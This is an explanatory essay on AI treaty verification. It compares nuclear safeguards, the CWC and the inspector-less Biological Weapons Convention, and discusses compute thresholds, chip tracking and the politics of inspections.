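# The biological and chemical weapons conventions as models for verifying AI treaties

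## What verification means and why nuclear treaties are the usual model for AI

Most of the world's states have given up germ and chemical weapons by joining the Biological Weapons Convention (BWC) and the Chemical Weapons Convention (CWC). The BWC opened for signature in 1972, entered into force in 1975 and has no inspectors. The CWC, in force since 1997, has an inspectorate, the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) in The Hague. Both treaties deal with dual-use materials, meaning ones with both peaceful and hostile uses. They come up in discussions of artificial intelligence (AI) because AI hardware is also dual-use, and the same chips can run medical research or a cyberattack. No treaty yet limits how far states may develop advanced AI. Anyone who wants one has to explain how its members could check on each other, and people have usually looked to nuclear arms control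 for an answer.

### The tools of verification

Verification means gathering and judging evidence on whether the parties to a treaty keep it. It usually starts with a declaration, a state's own report of the items, sites or activities that the treaty covers. Under New START, the 2010 treaty that capped American and Russian long-range nuclear forces, each government told the other how many missiles it had and where. Baker (2023) explains in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* that even a false declaration is useful to the other side. If a government reports a number for every base, a visit to one base can expose the lie, whereas a false national total could go undetected until someone had found most of the bases. Syria, for example, told the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) that it had bought barite, a dense mineral, to shield radiotherapy rooms in hospitals,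 but the shipping papers listed the purpose as acid filtration. The IAEA noted the mismatch in its report concluding that Syria had very likely tried to build a secret reactor.

A routine inspection is a regular visit to a declared site to check its declaration. At a plant that holds nuclear fuel, IAEA inspectors count containers, weigh them, measure their radiation and send samples to a laboratory. They typically do this every one, three or twelve months, depending on the material. An operator might take a lot of material from a few containers or a little from many, so the inspectors measure many containers quickly and roughly, and a random sample carefully.

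A challenge inspection, a term from the CWC, is a short-notice visit to any suspected site, declared or not, at another party's request. The closest nuclear equivalent is an IAEA power called complementary access, where the agency itself makes the request. In Iran, the agency used it to wipe surfaces for stray particles, a method called environmental sampling, at three suspected sites. Samples from all three contained traces of processed uranium that Iran struggled to explain.

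Other tools work from a distance. Satellites photograph missile silos, and a worldwide network of about 300 sensor stations picks up the shock waves and airborne particles of nuclear explosions. The network detected all six of North Korea's known tests. Governments accept remote tools most easily. The Soviet Union refused inspectors in the first US–Soviet arms limitation agreements because it feared spying, so the two sides relied on satellites and other remote tools.

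When treaties allow inspections, negotiators have had to protect the host's secrets. Under New START, the host opened the front end of a missile but put a soft cover over the warheads, so that inspectors could count them without learning their design. Arms controllers use the term "managed access" for rules that let a site hide secrets while still showing that it complies.

### Two nuclear forms

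Nuclear verification comes in two main forms. In *Trust, but P(verify)* (2026), Ankit Panda, who studies nuclear policy at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, and James McKeon complain that writers on AI tend to "flow freely between both".

The IAEA uses accounting and inspections, known as safeguards, to check that civilian nuclear material does not go into weapons. International officials look inside one state's energy industry to notice in good time if a significant quantity goes missing. States without nuclear weapons accept these checks under the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968. In arms limitation between rivals, by contrast, two governments agree on a cap or a ban, write a protocol for checking it, and then each judge whether the other is complying. These checks can be very intrusive. *If you can't trust then verify*, an essay on the AI-safety forum LessWrong, describes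 how American inspectors spent two decades outside a Russian missile factory, X-raying any container big enough to hold a banned missile, while Russian inspectors did the same in Utah.

It is easy to find people mixing up two kinds of nuclear verification, counting weapons and checking power plants. In *We need AI treaties*, a podcast from the Center for Humane Technology, an American non-profit, the speaker credits nuclear restraint to technology that could verify the number of warheads and tell whether a nuclear device was for a weapon or a power plant. Different people did these jobs under different rules. American and Russian officials counted missiles, with quotas of 10 to 28 inspections a year, while IAEA staff checked the power plants.

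An agreement between the United States and China to limit the size of the AI models each may train would be a bargain between rivals, like New START. But inspectors would be checking commercial data centres that also run work for other customers, which is much closer to what the IAEA does. Neither approach to verification would be enough on its own.

### What an AI treaty would count

Inspectors need something to count. For AI, they could count the specialised chips that companies use to train and run models, the data centres that house those chips, and training runs above some threshold of compute. Compute is the computing work that goes into training or running a model. A training run is the process that produces a model from data, and it uses a great deal of compute.

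An inspector who knows how many chips a company has, and how fast they are, can calculate the largest training run it could finish in a given time. For example, ten thousand chips that can each do 10¹⁵ operations a second, running at 40 per cent of that speed for 100 days, perform about 3.5 × 10²⁵ operations. The inspector still wouldn't know whether the company used the chips for that training run or to answer customers' questions.

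Baker imagines a few leading AI countries agreeing that any training run above a high compute threshold needs advance approval from an independent safety auditor. The threshold would have to fall over time, because better algorithms let developers get the same results from less compute. The IAEA has a more stable threshold, treating eight kilograms of plutonium as enough for one bomb. Critics think a bomb needs less, but nobody expects the figure to shrink every year.

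Chips are compared with uranium because both are hard to produce and easier to track than the other things needed. Weapon-usable uranium or plutonium is the hardest part of a bomb to get; design and assembly are relatively simple. The material is also fairly rare and gives off radiation, so officials can track it. The most compute-intensive AI training needs very large numbers of chips, and few firms can make the best ones. AI's other main ingredients, algorithms and data, are much harder to track. The comparison is weaker for inspections, because an inspector can measure a sample to tell uranium enriched for reactor fuel from uranium enriched far enough for a bomb, while a chip in a rack looks the same whatever it is computing.

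### Baker's case for the nuclear model

Baker did most of this research as an independent contractor with OpenAI's policy research team, and knew of no earlier work that looked closely at the verification side of the nuclear analogy. Baker chose nuclear history mainly because it offers the most examples, with over a dozen international agreements that have verification requirements and over fifty years of practice. Outside the nuclear field, Baker counts only two major agreements since the Second World War, the CWC and the Treaty on Conventional Armed Forces in Europe, whose parties have since abandoned it. This difference largely explains why the nuclear model is the usual one, but it is not evidence that AI resembles nuclear weapons more than it resembles chemistry.

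Baker reports a good record with one major exception. In each of three families of treaty (non-proliferation, US–Russian limits, test bans), the strongest widely used verification system has had no known major failure. No state has tried to divert a significant quantity of material from a facility under the IAEA's standard safeguards, which date from the early 1970s. But those safeguards covered only the sites that states declared. Iran, Iraq, Libya and Syria all built secret facilities while under them, and the IAEA did not notice. Iraq came close to building a bomb, doing some of the work in buildings next to ones that inspectors were visiting, and the world found out only because Iraq lost the 1991 Gulf War.

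Negotiators had left this gap because they assumed that national intelligence agencies would find and report secret plants, and that most states could not master the whole fuel cycle alone. They also thought governments would never let inspectors roam. After Iraq, the IAEA negotiated a stronger add-on agreement, the Additional Protocol, which gives inspectors access to undeclared places. More than half of the states without nuclear weapons have adopted it.

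It is debatable how reassuring the Additional Protocol is. Baker calls it nearly untested, since no state is known to have tried to build a secret fuel plant while under it. The IAEA still relies on tips from intelligence agencies to know where to look. For 2021, it was still evaluating whether 60 of the 132 states with both agreements had undeclared material or activities. The same worry applies to AI, because a system that audits declared data centres perfectly could still miss an undeclared one.

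Baker lists ways in which the AI problem resembles the nuclear one. Both involve dual-use equipment, and even permitted uses of it involve secrets. A treaty would cover both governments and companies, and verified inventories would help, whether of uranium or of high-end chips. But AI has no obvious counterpart to environmental sampling, because a forbidden training run leaves no dust to sample. Inspectors might also have to judge compliance from limited access to code, hardware or models, which has no precedent in nuclear history. Another difference is that governments negotiated nuclear checks after everyone had seen what the weapons do. AI verification has an advantage in its supply chain, because a few firms dominate the production of advanced chips, while uranium sources and processing plants are more scattered.

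Baker considers what would happen if states required chips with a built-in means of verification, such as a log of the chip's activity that shows any tampering. Nuclear experience suggests that objections would centre on secrecy, cost and the lack of legal precedent. For each objection, Baker finds a nuclear system that faced a similar or greater difficulty but was still adopted and worked. For example, the United States and the Soviet Union told each other where their nuclear bases were, which is surely more sensitive than the address of a data centre. The argument depends on preparing two things: methods for checking chips that protect privacy at an acceptable price, and a modest first verification system that states can strengthen later, as they did with the IAEA's.

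The argument is careful but narrower than people sometimes suggest. It covers only very large training runs in data centres, and it assumes that nobody can get around the rules by using ordinary consumer chips. It also matches each difficulty with whichever nuclear system coped with it, but an AI treaty would face all of these difficulties at once.

### Doubts about the analogy, and newer work

New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian long-range nuclear forces, expired in February 2026, years after inspections under it had stopped. *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror* (Kimball, 2026), by the head of the Arms Control Association, describes the United States, China and Russia as all seeking to upgrade their arsenals. The treaty's lapse does not change Baker's findings about whether the inspections worked, but it shows that a working verification method counts for little once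 governments lose interest in the agreement.

Panda and McKeon write that technology has at times held nuclear verification back, but that the main obstacles have been political, at home and abroad. They expect the same for AI. The 1963 test-ban talks fit the pattern. In *Proving the Negative*, Daley (2026) sums up the gap between Washington and Moscow by the number of inspections a year each would accept. The Americans wanted seven, and the Soviets offered at most three. The two sides agreed to ban tests in the air, in space and under water, but not underground.

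Panda and Christopher David LaRoche develop these doubts about the nuclear analogy further in a *Foreign Affairs* essay and a podcast. In the podcast, *The Limits of the AI Nuclear Analogy*, LaRoche and Panda (2026) argue that governing AI at home is harder and more urgent than building international frameworks, and should come first. Panda and McKeon object to using the analogy loosely, but they identify verification as one area where it offers useful guidance.

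The National Institute for Public Policy, an American defence think tank, argues that it is a category error to treat AI as a class of weapons that states can count and cap, because AI is a general-purpose capability and the contest is over inputs such as compute, chip factories and talent (NIPP, 2026). This objection applies to any plan to count AI systems like missiles, but much less to counting chips, which are among the inputs the institute names.

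Technical work has since moved beyond Baker's sketch. In *Verification for International AI Governance*, written for the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, Harack (2025) outlines approaches that look workable for some agreements, but expects severe political trouble for others, especially detailed rules on mobile AI devices in weapons. An article in Lawfare describes cryptographic methods that would let one state run an agreed program on its private data and prove the result to another without revealing the data. If such methods prove practical at scale, they would supply the first of Baker's two preparations and improve on the soft cover over the warheads. In *Trust but Quantify*, Wan, Miars and colleagues (2026) at Uppsala University have begun to measure how intensive verification was in past arms control agreements, with AI in mind.

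### Where talks stood in late 2026

Interest in verification rose sharply in 2026. According to Amodo's *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development*, leading figures from all the major AI developers asked the US government on 28 July to support tools for deliberately pacing automated AI development.

The first result was domestic. On 29 September President Trump and six AI companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, Trump's preferred name for AI. The accord is voluntary, and Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, lists its contents as internal controls, audits and board oversight. The Straits Times reported in *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026) that Trump also plans a ten-person board to oversee AI safety. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns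 day of accelerating ambition*, summarises the terms for the companies as pressing ahead, projecting optimism and policing themselves. In early November Mahmood (2026), in *The AI accord leaves weapons out*, pointed out that nothing in the accord legally compels the signatories to act. External audits are a form of verification, but they apply only to companies, and the accord gives other states nothing to check.

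Mahmood also doubts that a deal with China is near, arguing that past arms control treaties succeeded between equals and that some in Washington want a lead of up to two years before they negotiate. The claim about past treaties is roughly true of US–Soviet arms limits but not of IAEA safeguards, which openly treat the five recognised nuclear powers and all other states unequally.

The United States and China were talking about AI, but not yet about limits on it. *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel* (Wu, 2026) reported that after a September summit in Washington, the two governments agreed to set up a channel for AI-related incidents and to hold an AI dialogue in November. The dialogue was still pending on 17 November, and EconoTimes (2026), in *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November*, noted that neither side had said who would staff the channel or what would follow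 an alert. A separate pact that month between the United States and eight partners dealt with protecting AI supply chains from risks involving China.

Later in November, in Shenzhen, Trump and Xi Jinping agreed that humans should stay involved in major military decisions made with AI. *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that neither government explained how this would work. Governments guard access to military systems most closely, and counting chips would not show whether either side was keeping the pledge.

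## Why the Biological Weapons Convention has no inspectors, and what followed

Governments have accepted a weapons pledge without verification before. The BWC has 189 member states, but it gives none of them the right to inspect another. The treaty has only 15 articles, according to UNODA's *Biological Weapons Convention*, a summary by the UN's disarmament office.

### What the treaty contains

In Article I, members promise never to develop, produce, stockpile, acquire or keep biological agents or toxins "of types and in quantities that have no justification" for peaceful purposes such as medicine. This rule, known as the general purpose criterion, bans an agent according to its purpose and quantity, not by name alone. For example, a vaccine laboratory may keep a small stock of anthrax bacteria, but it would struggle to justify a tonne of them dried and milled to float in the air.

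Giordano (2025), in *Biotechnologies and the Treaty Gap*, credits the breadth of this rule with helping the treaty survive decades of scientific change. That breadth also turns disputes into arguments about interpretation, such as when a gene-editing platform stops being peaceful research. *The INTENT Framework* (2025), from NTI, an American non-profit that works on nuclear and biological threats, traces the lack of verification to the same feature, since a breach depends on intent and malicious intent is hard to prove.

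Under Article V, parties that suspect a breach consult each other. Cuba called a meeting of all the parties in 1997, accusing the United States of spreading a crop pest, and Russia called one in 2022 over American-funded laboratories in Ukraine. The parties did not agree on a finding at either meeting.

Article VI lets any member of the convention complain to the UN Security Council, and obliges every member to cooperate if the Council investigates. Russia made such a complaint in 2022. Two Council members voted for an investigation, ten abstained, and the United States, Britain and France voted against. Each of those three has a veto, as do Russia and China, so the Council cannot investigate any of these five states without its consent.

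Since 1987, members have also sent in yearly reports, known as confidence-building measures, on topics including high-security laboratories, defence research and unusual outbreaks of disease. Governments disagree about whether these reports are wholly voluntary, many states skip them, and no one visits to check them. According to CBW Events' *The Sixth Session of the BWC Working Group* (2025), delegates accepted that the reports can encourage compliance but are not designed to assess it.

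The UN Secretary-General can investigate an alleged attack with biological weapons. That power comes from the General Assembly and the Security Council rather than the BWC, and it covers the use of these weapons but not their secret production.

*Confidence-Building Measures for Artificial Intelligence* (2023), the proceedings of a workshop, wrongly lists the BWC with the CWC and the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty as agreements with third-party verification. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (2024) correctly describes the BWC as having no formal process for inspections. The error matters because it makes the BWC's failures look like failures of inspection, even though there were no inspections.

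### Technical and political reasons for the gap

When Britain proposed a separate treaty on biological weapons in 1968, it said that verification was not then technically possible. Part of the difficulty is permanent. Nuclear and chemical inspectors can compare the quantity of a material entering a plant with the quantity leaving it, but CBW Events explains that this method works badly in biology because living organisms reproduce and die. Given enough nutrients, a bacterium that divides every half hour would have about 280 trillion descendants after a day, so someone could start a weapons programme from a vial whose absence nobody would notice.

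Biological work is also widely scattered. In *Strengthening compliance and verification under the Biological Weapons Convention*, a paper for the International Science Council, Zakaria and Naik (2025) conclude that nobody could verify all biological research. Checking only the highest-security laboratories would not be enough, since a weapon could come from a less secure site or a network of small ones. They suggest combining many signs, such as odd purchases and unusual outbreaks, and grading compliance on a scale.

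Politics shaped the treaty too. Britain's 1969 draft would have let the UN Secretary-General investigate alleged use, but the negotiators dropped even that provision. In nuclear talks during the same years, the Soviet Union was refusing to accept foreign inspectors. President Nixon had renounced biological weapons in November 1969, and his administration thought they had little military value, so it had less reason to hold out for inspections.

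The United States certified its own compliance with the treaty. In January 1976 the heads of all federal departments and agencies told the President that their organisations complied, and other members had to rely on those assurances.

### The Soviet programme

The Soviet Union, one of the treaty's three depositaries (the governments that hold its founding documents), expanded its biological weapons programme after signing. Much of the work took place in Biopreparat, a network of institutes and factories that posed as a civilian pharmaceutical enterprise. Ken Alibek, its former deputy head, later put its staff at more than 30,000.

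In April 1979 anthrax broke out in the city of Sverdlovsk, killing at least 66 people. The United States asked for an explanation in 1980, and Soviet officials blamed tainted meat. Some Western scientists found this plausible, and no one could demand access to check.

The geography of the outbreak eventually settled its cause. Matthew Meselson and colleagues investigated in the city after the Soviet collapse and published *The Sverdlovsk Anthrax Outbreak of 1979* in *Science* in 1994. They mapped where victims had been during the day in early April. Most had been in a narrow strip running downwind from a military microbiology centre, and livestock had died in villages farther along the same line. The wind direction pointed to a release on Monday 2 April. This was good evidence of an accident at a military site, but it came 15 years late and depended on people having died.

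Defectors revealed the scale of the programme. Vladimir Pasechnik, who ran a Biopreparat institute in Leningrad, fled to Britain in 1989, and Alibek left for the United States in 1992. Russian President Boris Yeltsin admitted the violation that year.

Alibek's memoir, *Biohazard* (1999), describes how he had believed that the Americans were running a secret programme too, and changed his mind after touring American sites with a Soviet delegation in December 1991. One man's recollection proves little about what Soviet leaders thought, but it suggests that inspections might have removed an excuse for the Soviet programme as well as exposing it.

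In September 1992 the United States, Britain and Russia agreed to open their non-military biological sites to each other, with military sites to follow. Inspectors visited non-military sites in all three countries in 1993 and 1994. David Kelly, a British inspector who took part, recounts in *The Trilateral Agreement* (2002) how the process broke down over the military sites. Russia never opened its military laboratories, which were the most important sites.

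States still suspect each other of breaking the treaty. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (2026) notes that the US government's 2025 compliance report accused Russia and North Korea of violating it, while a Russian parliamentary commission has accused the United States. Yet no state has withdrawn, and biological weapons have not spread the way many people feared. The ban may have helped by making the weapons disreputable, though their limited military value would also explain some of the restraint.

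### What inspectors found in Iraq

Iraq is the main test of what inspectors can do in biology when a government cannot legally refuse them. After the 1991 Gulf War, the Security Council gave a special commission, UNSCOM, the right to go anywhere in the country. Iraq told UNSCOM that it had run only a small research programme. Inspectors visited Al Hakam, the main production plant, in 1991, but Iraq passed it off as a civilian factory and later said it made animal feed.

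Trade records exposed Iraq's biological weapons programme. In April 1995, UNSCOM reported to the Council that Iraq had imported about 39 tonnes of growth medium, the nutrient mix in which bacteria multiply, in 1988 alone. Iraqi hospitals used less than 200 kilograms a year. Iraq could not account for about 17 tonnes.

On 1 July 1995 Iraq admitted that it had produced biological agents, but it admitted to putting them in weapons only after Hussein Kamel, Saddam Hussein's son-in-law and the former head of the weapons programmes, defected that August. The output it declared included about 19,000 litres of concentrated botulinum toxin and 8,500 litres of concentrated anthrax, and it said it had loaded part of this into bombs and 25 missile warheads. UNSCOM supervised the demolition of Al Hakam in 1996.

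The inspectors did find Iraq's programme, but it took them four years with almost unlimited legal powers, and they needed suppliers' records as well as access to buildings. They could never show that the programme had ended. Iraq said it had secretly destroyed its weapons in 1991 and kept no proper records, and no one could confirm the amounts. After the 2003 invasion, American investigators found no stockpile and judged that Iraq had probably destroyed its weapons in 1991 and 1992.

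Iraq had little choice about admitting UNSCOM because it had been defeated and was under sanctions. No major power would accept the same terms, so UNSCOM's work there is roughly the most that inspectors can achieve in biology.

### The protocol that failed in 2001

The end of the Cold War and the war with Iraq gave members a reason to reconsider verification. In 1991 they asked a group of government experts, known as VEREX, whether it was feasible. The group examined 21 possible measures, both on-site and off-site, and reported in September 1993 that some of them would strengthen the treaty. The experts did not promise that inspectors would detect every violation, but they no longer considered the task hopeless. Their findings weaken the purely technical explanation for why the convention has no inspectors.

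Negotiations on a legally binding protocol began in 1995. The draft would have created an organisation with inspectors to visit declared sites and investigate suspicious ones. States could not agree on how far the visits should go or on export controls, which some developing countries saw as a barrier to peaceful trade. Russia wanted lists of agents and quantity thresholds, but other governments feared these would narrow the general purpose criterion. In March 2001 the chairman, Tibor Tóth of Hungary, offered a compromise text.

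The United States rejected the proposed verification protocol on 25 July 2001. Its negotiator, Donald Mahley, told the other delegations that the protocol would not improve their ability to verify compliance and would do little to deter cheating. He also argued that it would put defence and commercial secrets at risk and endanger existing export controls.

The first two objections, that the visits were too weak to catch anyone and that they were intrusive enough to do damage, could both be true. A visitor might learn how a company grows a valuable strain but nothing about an undeclared laboratory elsewhere. But the objections overlook what partial checks could still do. For example, they could force a cheat to keep work away from declared sites, and work found at an undeclared site would be harder to explain.

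The timing suggests that biology was not the only reason. The Bush administration was in its first year and was also rejecting the Kyoto climate protocol and preparing to leave the Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty. In September 2001 *The New York Times* revealed secret American biodefence projects, including one that built and tested a copy of a Soviet germ bomblet. The government considered this work defensive and legal, but inspectors would have had to judge its intent for themselves.

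That December the United States proposed ending the negotiating group's mandate, and the treaty's review conference adjourned for a year. The mandate still formally exists.

### The working group in late 2026

Verification returned to the agenda in 2022, when a review conference set up a working group to strengthen the treaty. The group's mandate covers seven topics, one of which is compliance and verification. The group works by consensus, so any member can block a decision. In December 2024 Russia blocked a plan to adopt two less contentious parts of its work early, one on scientific advice and one on cooperation and assistance.

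By the end of the August 2026 session, delegates had agreed 93.5 per cent of the draft report, either formally or in informal talks. CBW Events' *The Ninth Session of the BWC Working Group* (2026) notes that none of this binds them unless they accept the whole document. Export restrictions and sanctions were among the hardest remaining disputes. Iran and Russia had raised objections in recent sessions, and the United States questioned the words "legally-binding" in the passage on verification.

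The BWC Working Group's *Draft final report of the Working Group* (2025), which delegates have since revised, proposes another working group to develop verification measures, so even adopting it in full would not give the convention inspectors. The new group would consider compulsory declarations, on-site checks, investigations and perhaps a permanent organisation. It would report to the review conference after next, expected in 2032, 60 years after the treaty opened for signature.

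The last scheduled session opened in Geneva on 7 December 2026, and delegates had five days to finish. In a video message, UN Secretary-General António Guterres reminded them that the treaty has no means of verifying compliance (The Brussels Times, *UN chief warns against spread of AI-enhanced biological weapons*, 2026). Leonardo Bencini, the Italian diplomat who presided over the 2022 conference, had warned in August that without an agreement "the whole process risks imploding".

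### Can states repair a treaty later?

Some people who study arms control for AI conclude from this history that states settle the shape of a treaty during a short period, which political scientists call a critical juncture, and find it very hard to change afterwards. If that is right, an AI treaty signed without verification would probably stay that way. A counterargument is that states' interests change, and so do leaders' ideas of what those interests are. Such changes brought verification back onto the agenda in 1991 and again in 2022.

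Under Article XI of the BWC, an amendment takes effect once a majority of members accept it, but only for those that do. A majority could therefore add inspections, and the states that the others most want to inspect could stay out. To avoid this, negotiators keep seeking consensus, which allows a few governments to block inspections.

Changing interests have reopened the question of adding inspectors to the BWC several times, but they have also closed it. The Clinton administration supported a verification protocol, and its successor rejected one within months of taking office. President Trump promised in 2025 to lead work on an AI system for verifying the BWC, yet a year later American delegates were questioning binding measures. Opponents of the ABM Treaty did overturn a settled arrangement after 30 years, but they needed only one government to withdraw, whereas adding inspectors to the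 BWC requires the states under suspicion to agree.

The discovery of Iraq's secret weapons programmes shook confidence in both nuclear safeguards and the BWC. The IAEA had its Additional Protocol ready by 1997. The BWC's members were still negotiating a verification protocol in 2001, when the United States pulled out of the talks, and the treaty had no permanent staff until 2006, when it got three. Biology is harder to check, which explains part of the difference. But the IAEA also had inspectors, laboratories and a budget in place, so its members only had to agree to extend the inspectors' reach. That fits Baker's advice to start small with AI.

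The negotiators of 1972 may still have been right to accept a treaty without inspections. The Soviet Union opposed inspections, so holding out for them would probably have meant no treaty for many years. The negotiators had left chemical weapons for separate talks, and the resulting treaty, which does have inspectors, opened for signature only in 1993.

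## The argument that AI resembles biology more than nuclear weapons

Some scholars and policy analysts expect limits on AI to run into the same trouble as the BWC. Few of them defend every step of the argument, but put together from their work it goes like this:

1. The same equipment and knowledge serve peaceful and hostile ends across a large civilian economy.
2. Whether an activity breaks the rules depends on its purpose, which inspectors cannot see.
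3. The work can be small, hidden and copied.
4. Inspections expose commercial and state secrets.
5. Rules on AI must therefore rest on norms and voluntary openness, or nobody can verify them at all.

### Shared equipment and knowledge

Almost every weapon has a civilian counterpart, so the label "dual-use" is of little help to an inspector. *Dual Use Deception* (Vaynman and Volpe, 2023) replaces it with two scales. "Distinguishability" is how easily an outsider can tell military uses from civilian ones. A battleship looks nothing like a cargo ship, but a fermenter that makes vaccines may look just like one that makes anthrax. "Integration" is how widely the armed forces and the civilian economy use the technology. Inspectors have to look closely when uses are hard to tell apart, and if the technology is also in wide use, a close look reveals things unrelated to the treaty. Vaynman and Volpe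 call this combination a "dead zone" for arms control.

They rated 24 weapons technologies, some of them over several periods. They did not rate AI, but their conclusion predicts where it will fall.

| Technology | Easy to tell uses apart? | Military integration | Civilian integration | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear, 1945–2020 | No | Low | Low | Treaty with intrusive inspections |
| Chemical, 1850–2020 | No | Low | High | Treaty with intrusive inspections |
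| Biological, 1953–2020 | No | Low | High | Treaty without verification |
| AI (forecast) | No | High | High | "Insurmountable challenges" |

Chemical and biological technology have the same ratings on both scales, yet Vaynman and Volpe put only biology in the dead zone. They attribute the difference to chemical weapons' narrow military role, but biological weapons also had a narrow role. The scales alone therefore cannot explain why the chemical treaty has inspectors and the biological treaty does not.

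The AI row is a forecast about military AI systems, whose purpose is hidden in their code. Vaynman and Volpe left components such as microprocessors out of their study, so it doesn't cover the chips that would be counted under a compute treaty. If the forecast is right, AI is a worse candidate for arms control than biology, because armed forces found few uses for germs and are finding many for AI.

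The line between peaceful and military nuclear technology is less clear than people often assume. *AI and the A-bomb* (Klyman and Piliero, 2024) points out that a country can run power reactors without enriching uranium to bomb grade or extracting plutonium, whereas AI has no separate harmful "mode". This separation holds for a country that buys its fuel, but a plant that enriches uranium for reactors can also enrich it for bombs, and an American intelligence estimate of 1963 called the early stages of a plutonium programme "scarcely distinguishable from a purely peaceful program". Vaynman and Volpe argue that governments could accept nuclear inspections because the technology was isolated. An inspector at a reactor learns little about the host's tanks or aircraft, whereas a data centre may be doing work for much of the economy.

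A technology's place on these scales can change. When the United States proposed a freeze on ballistic missiles in 1964, Soviet missiles and space rockets used the same boosters and launch sites. The Americans asked for inspections of both, the Soviets refused, and the talks failed. By the early 1970s missiles sat in silos, while space rockets had grown larger and flew from well-known launch centres. The Americans stopped asking for inspections, and the two governments agreed on limits. Nobody had redesigned the rockets to suit a treaty, but governments could change AI hardware for that purpose by requiring chips that keep a record of their use.

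### Breaches that depend on purpose

Under the BWC's general purpose criterion, the same culture of bacteria can be legal or illegal depending on what it is for. Much of AI has this problem. In Klyman and Piliero's example, a program that helps businesses write mass emails can just as easily write disinformation.

Military AI is even harder to verify, because no instrument can measure what a model will do. Help Net Security's *Proving what a military AI model will do is the real problem* contrasts this problem with verification under the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles, which banned the Soviet SS-20 but allowed the SS-25, whose first stage was identical. Inspectors could tell the two missiles apart by measuring neutrons from the warheads, because the SS-20 carried three and the SS-25 carried one.

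But a treaty can define a breach without referring to the purpose of the activity. Daley considers a hypothetical agreement in which the United States and China must declare in advance any training run above a set amount of compute. An undeclared run above that threshold is a breach whether the model is meant for weather forecasting or for war. Inspectors need to establish how much compute was used, but not what the developer intended.

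A limit on the size of training runs is crude. It catches harmless large runs and misses dangerous small ones, and Daley accepts that it governs "a feasible warning indicator, not capability itself". Still, it works better than a limit on the quantity of bacteria, because a small legal sample can grow into a large illegal one within days, whereas chips do not multiply. The objection that AI resembles biology is therefore strong against pledges about how armed forces use AI, such as the one Trump and Xi made in Shenzhen, but weak against limits on training runs.

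### Work that is small, hidden and copied

Unlike a secret biological programme, training a leading model requires a large computing cluster, which is hard to hide. A hundred thousand of Nvidia's H100 chips, with their servers and cooling, draw about 140 megawatts, enough for more than 100,000 American homes. Daley describes such a cluster as a physical industrial installation that depends on power, cooling, networking and a fragile chip supply chain.

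A training run produces weights, the numbers that make up the finished model. A trillion of them, stored at one byte each, fit on a drive the size of a phone. Many developers publish their weights, and anyone can then download the model and cheaply remove its safeguards with a little more training. Klyman and Piliero wrote in 2024 that many freely available models were just one generation behind the best.

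No treaty could recall a model after its release. But the strongest published models also begin as large training runs, so a treaty could cover them at that stage if the countries where developers train them had joined. The checks would have to work during training. Daley warns that if inspectors discover a forbidden run only after someone has copied the model, they have "information, not a warning".

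Gains in training efficiency are a more serious threat to any scheme for counting chips. Suppose the compute needed to reach a given ability halves every year. A training run that takes 10,000 chips today would take about 300 in five years, few enough to hide in a warehouse. Negotiators could keep lowering the threshold, but each reduction would cover more sites, until inspectors faced something like biology's scattered laboratories. Daley adds that reasoning models can gain new abilities by using more compute when they answer a question, without a new training run.

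Horowitz and Kahn (2025), in *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance*, argue that AI has no counterpart to uranium, an ingredient that a few suppliers can withhold. They cite reports of large-scale smuggling of Nvidia chips to China and think Chinese firms could in time catch up in making their own. Smuggling on that scale is strong evidence against relying on export controls but weaker evidence against a treaty under which China would declare its own chips. Even so, every smuggled chip would leave a gap in the records used to check that declaration.

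Harack thinks a serious effort could make it possible to verify rules for AI in data centres within a few years. For now, the comparison with biology fits finished models but not the largest training runs. How long those runs remain an exception depends mostly on how fast training gets cheaper.

### Inspections that expose secrets

Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, explain why a state might refuse inspectors even when it has nothing to hide. They model a bargain between one state that might arm in secret and another that watches it. A deal saves both of them the cost of an arms race or a war. The watching state can offer part of this saving as a reward for compliance, and withdraw it if it catches the other cheating. Without inspections, a deal can hold only if

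δ[λ + τ(1 − λ)]S ≥ δλG − k

Here S is the saving, and λ is the chance that one round of secret work produces a weapon, at which point everyone finds out. τ is the chance that the other side detects work that has not yet succeeded. G is how much better off the cheat would be with the weapon than under punishment, k is the cost of the work, and δ, a number just below 1, discounts the future. The left side is the cheat's expected loss, and the right side is its expected gain. Suppose S is 10, G is 50, k is 1 and λ is 0.1, and ignore δ. The expected gain is then 4, and the deal holds only if τ is at least one third.

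Inspectors raise the chance of detecting violations, but they may also learn where to aim missiles or how weak the host's army is, which would help the inspecting state in a war. If they learn enough, the inspecting state does better by breaking the agreement and using what it knows. Coe and Vaynman call this the trade-off between transparency and security. When it is severe, any inspection thorough enough to reassure one side is too dangerous for the other.

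Coe and Vaynman find the trade-off in several arms races. Between the world wars, France wanted inspections to make sure Germany stayed weak, while Britain resisted them for fear of revealing its own weaknesses. Limits on battleships succeeded because spies could count the ships. They also argue that Iraq obstructed inspectors after the Gulf War because it expected the United States to use their findings to overthrow Saddam Hussein. That may be right for the later years, but until 1995 Iraq was also hiding a biological weapons programme.

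Satellites are probably a closer match for AI than any of these. In 1984 the Reagan administration told Congress that nobody could verify a full ban on anti-satellite weapons, since spacecraft built for other jobs could also attack satellites. Inspections might have helped, but the administration thought they would reveal too much about American military and civilian activity in space. Three years later Reagan signed the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty, which allowed very intrusive inspections. Missiles were easier to tell apart from civilian technology, and inspecting them revealed less about other activities.

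According to Daley, a monitor checking a training run at a data centre might discover how quickly a country can mobilise its computing power, which sites do national-security work and how a leading company organises its research. Even a series of confirmations that each run was legal, with no further detail, could reveal the timing of a laboratory's experiments.

Daley goes further and argues that, in AI, improving one part of verification can make another part worse. Better software for analysing data helps inspectors detect cheating, but it also helps them extract secrets from the same data. The host therefore hands over less data, which leaves more doubt about compliance. Domestic opponents of the treaty use that doubt to demand stricter proof, which requires more access and revives the fear of spying.

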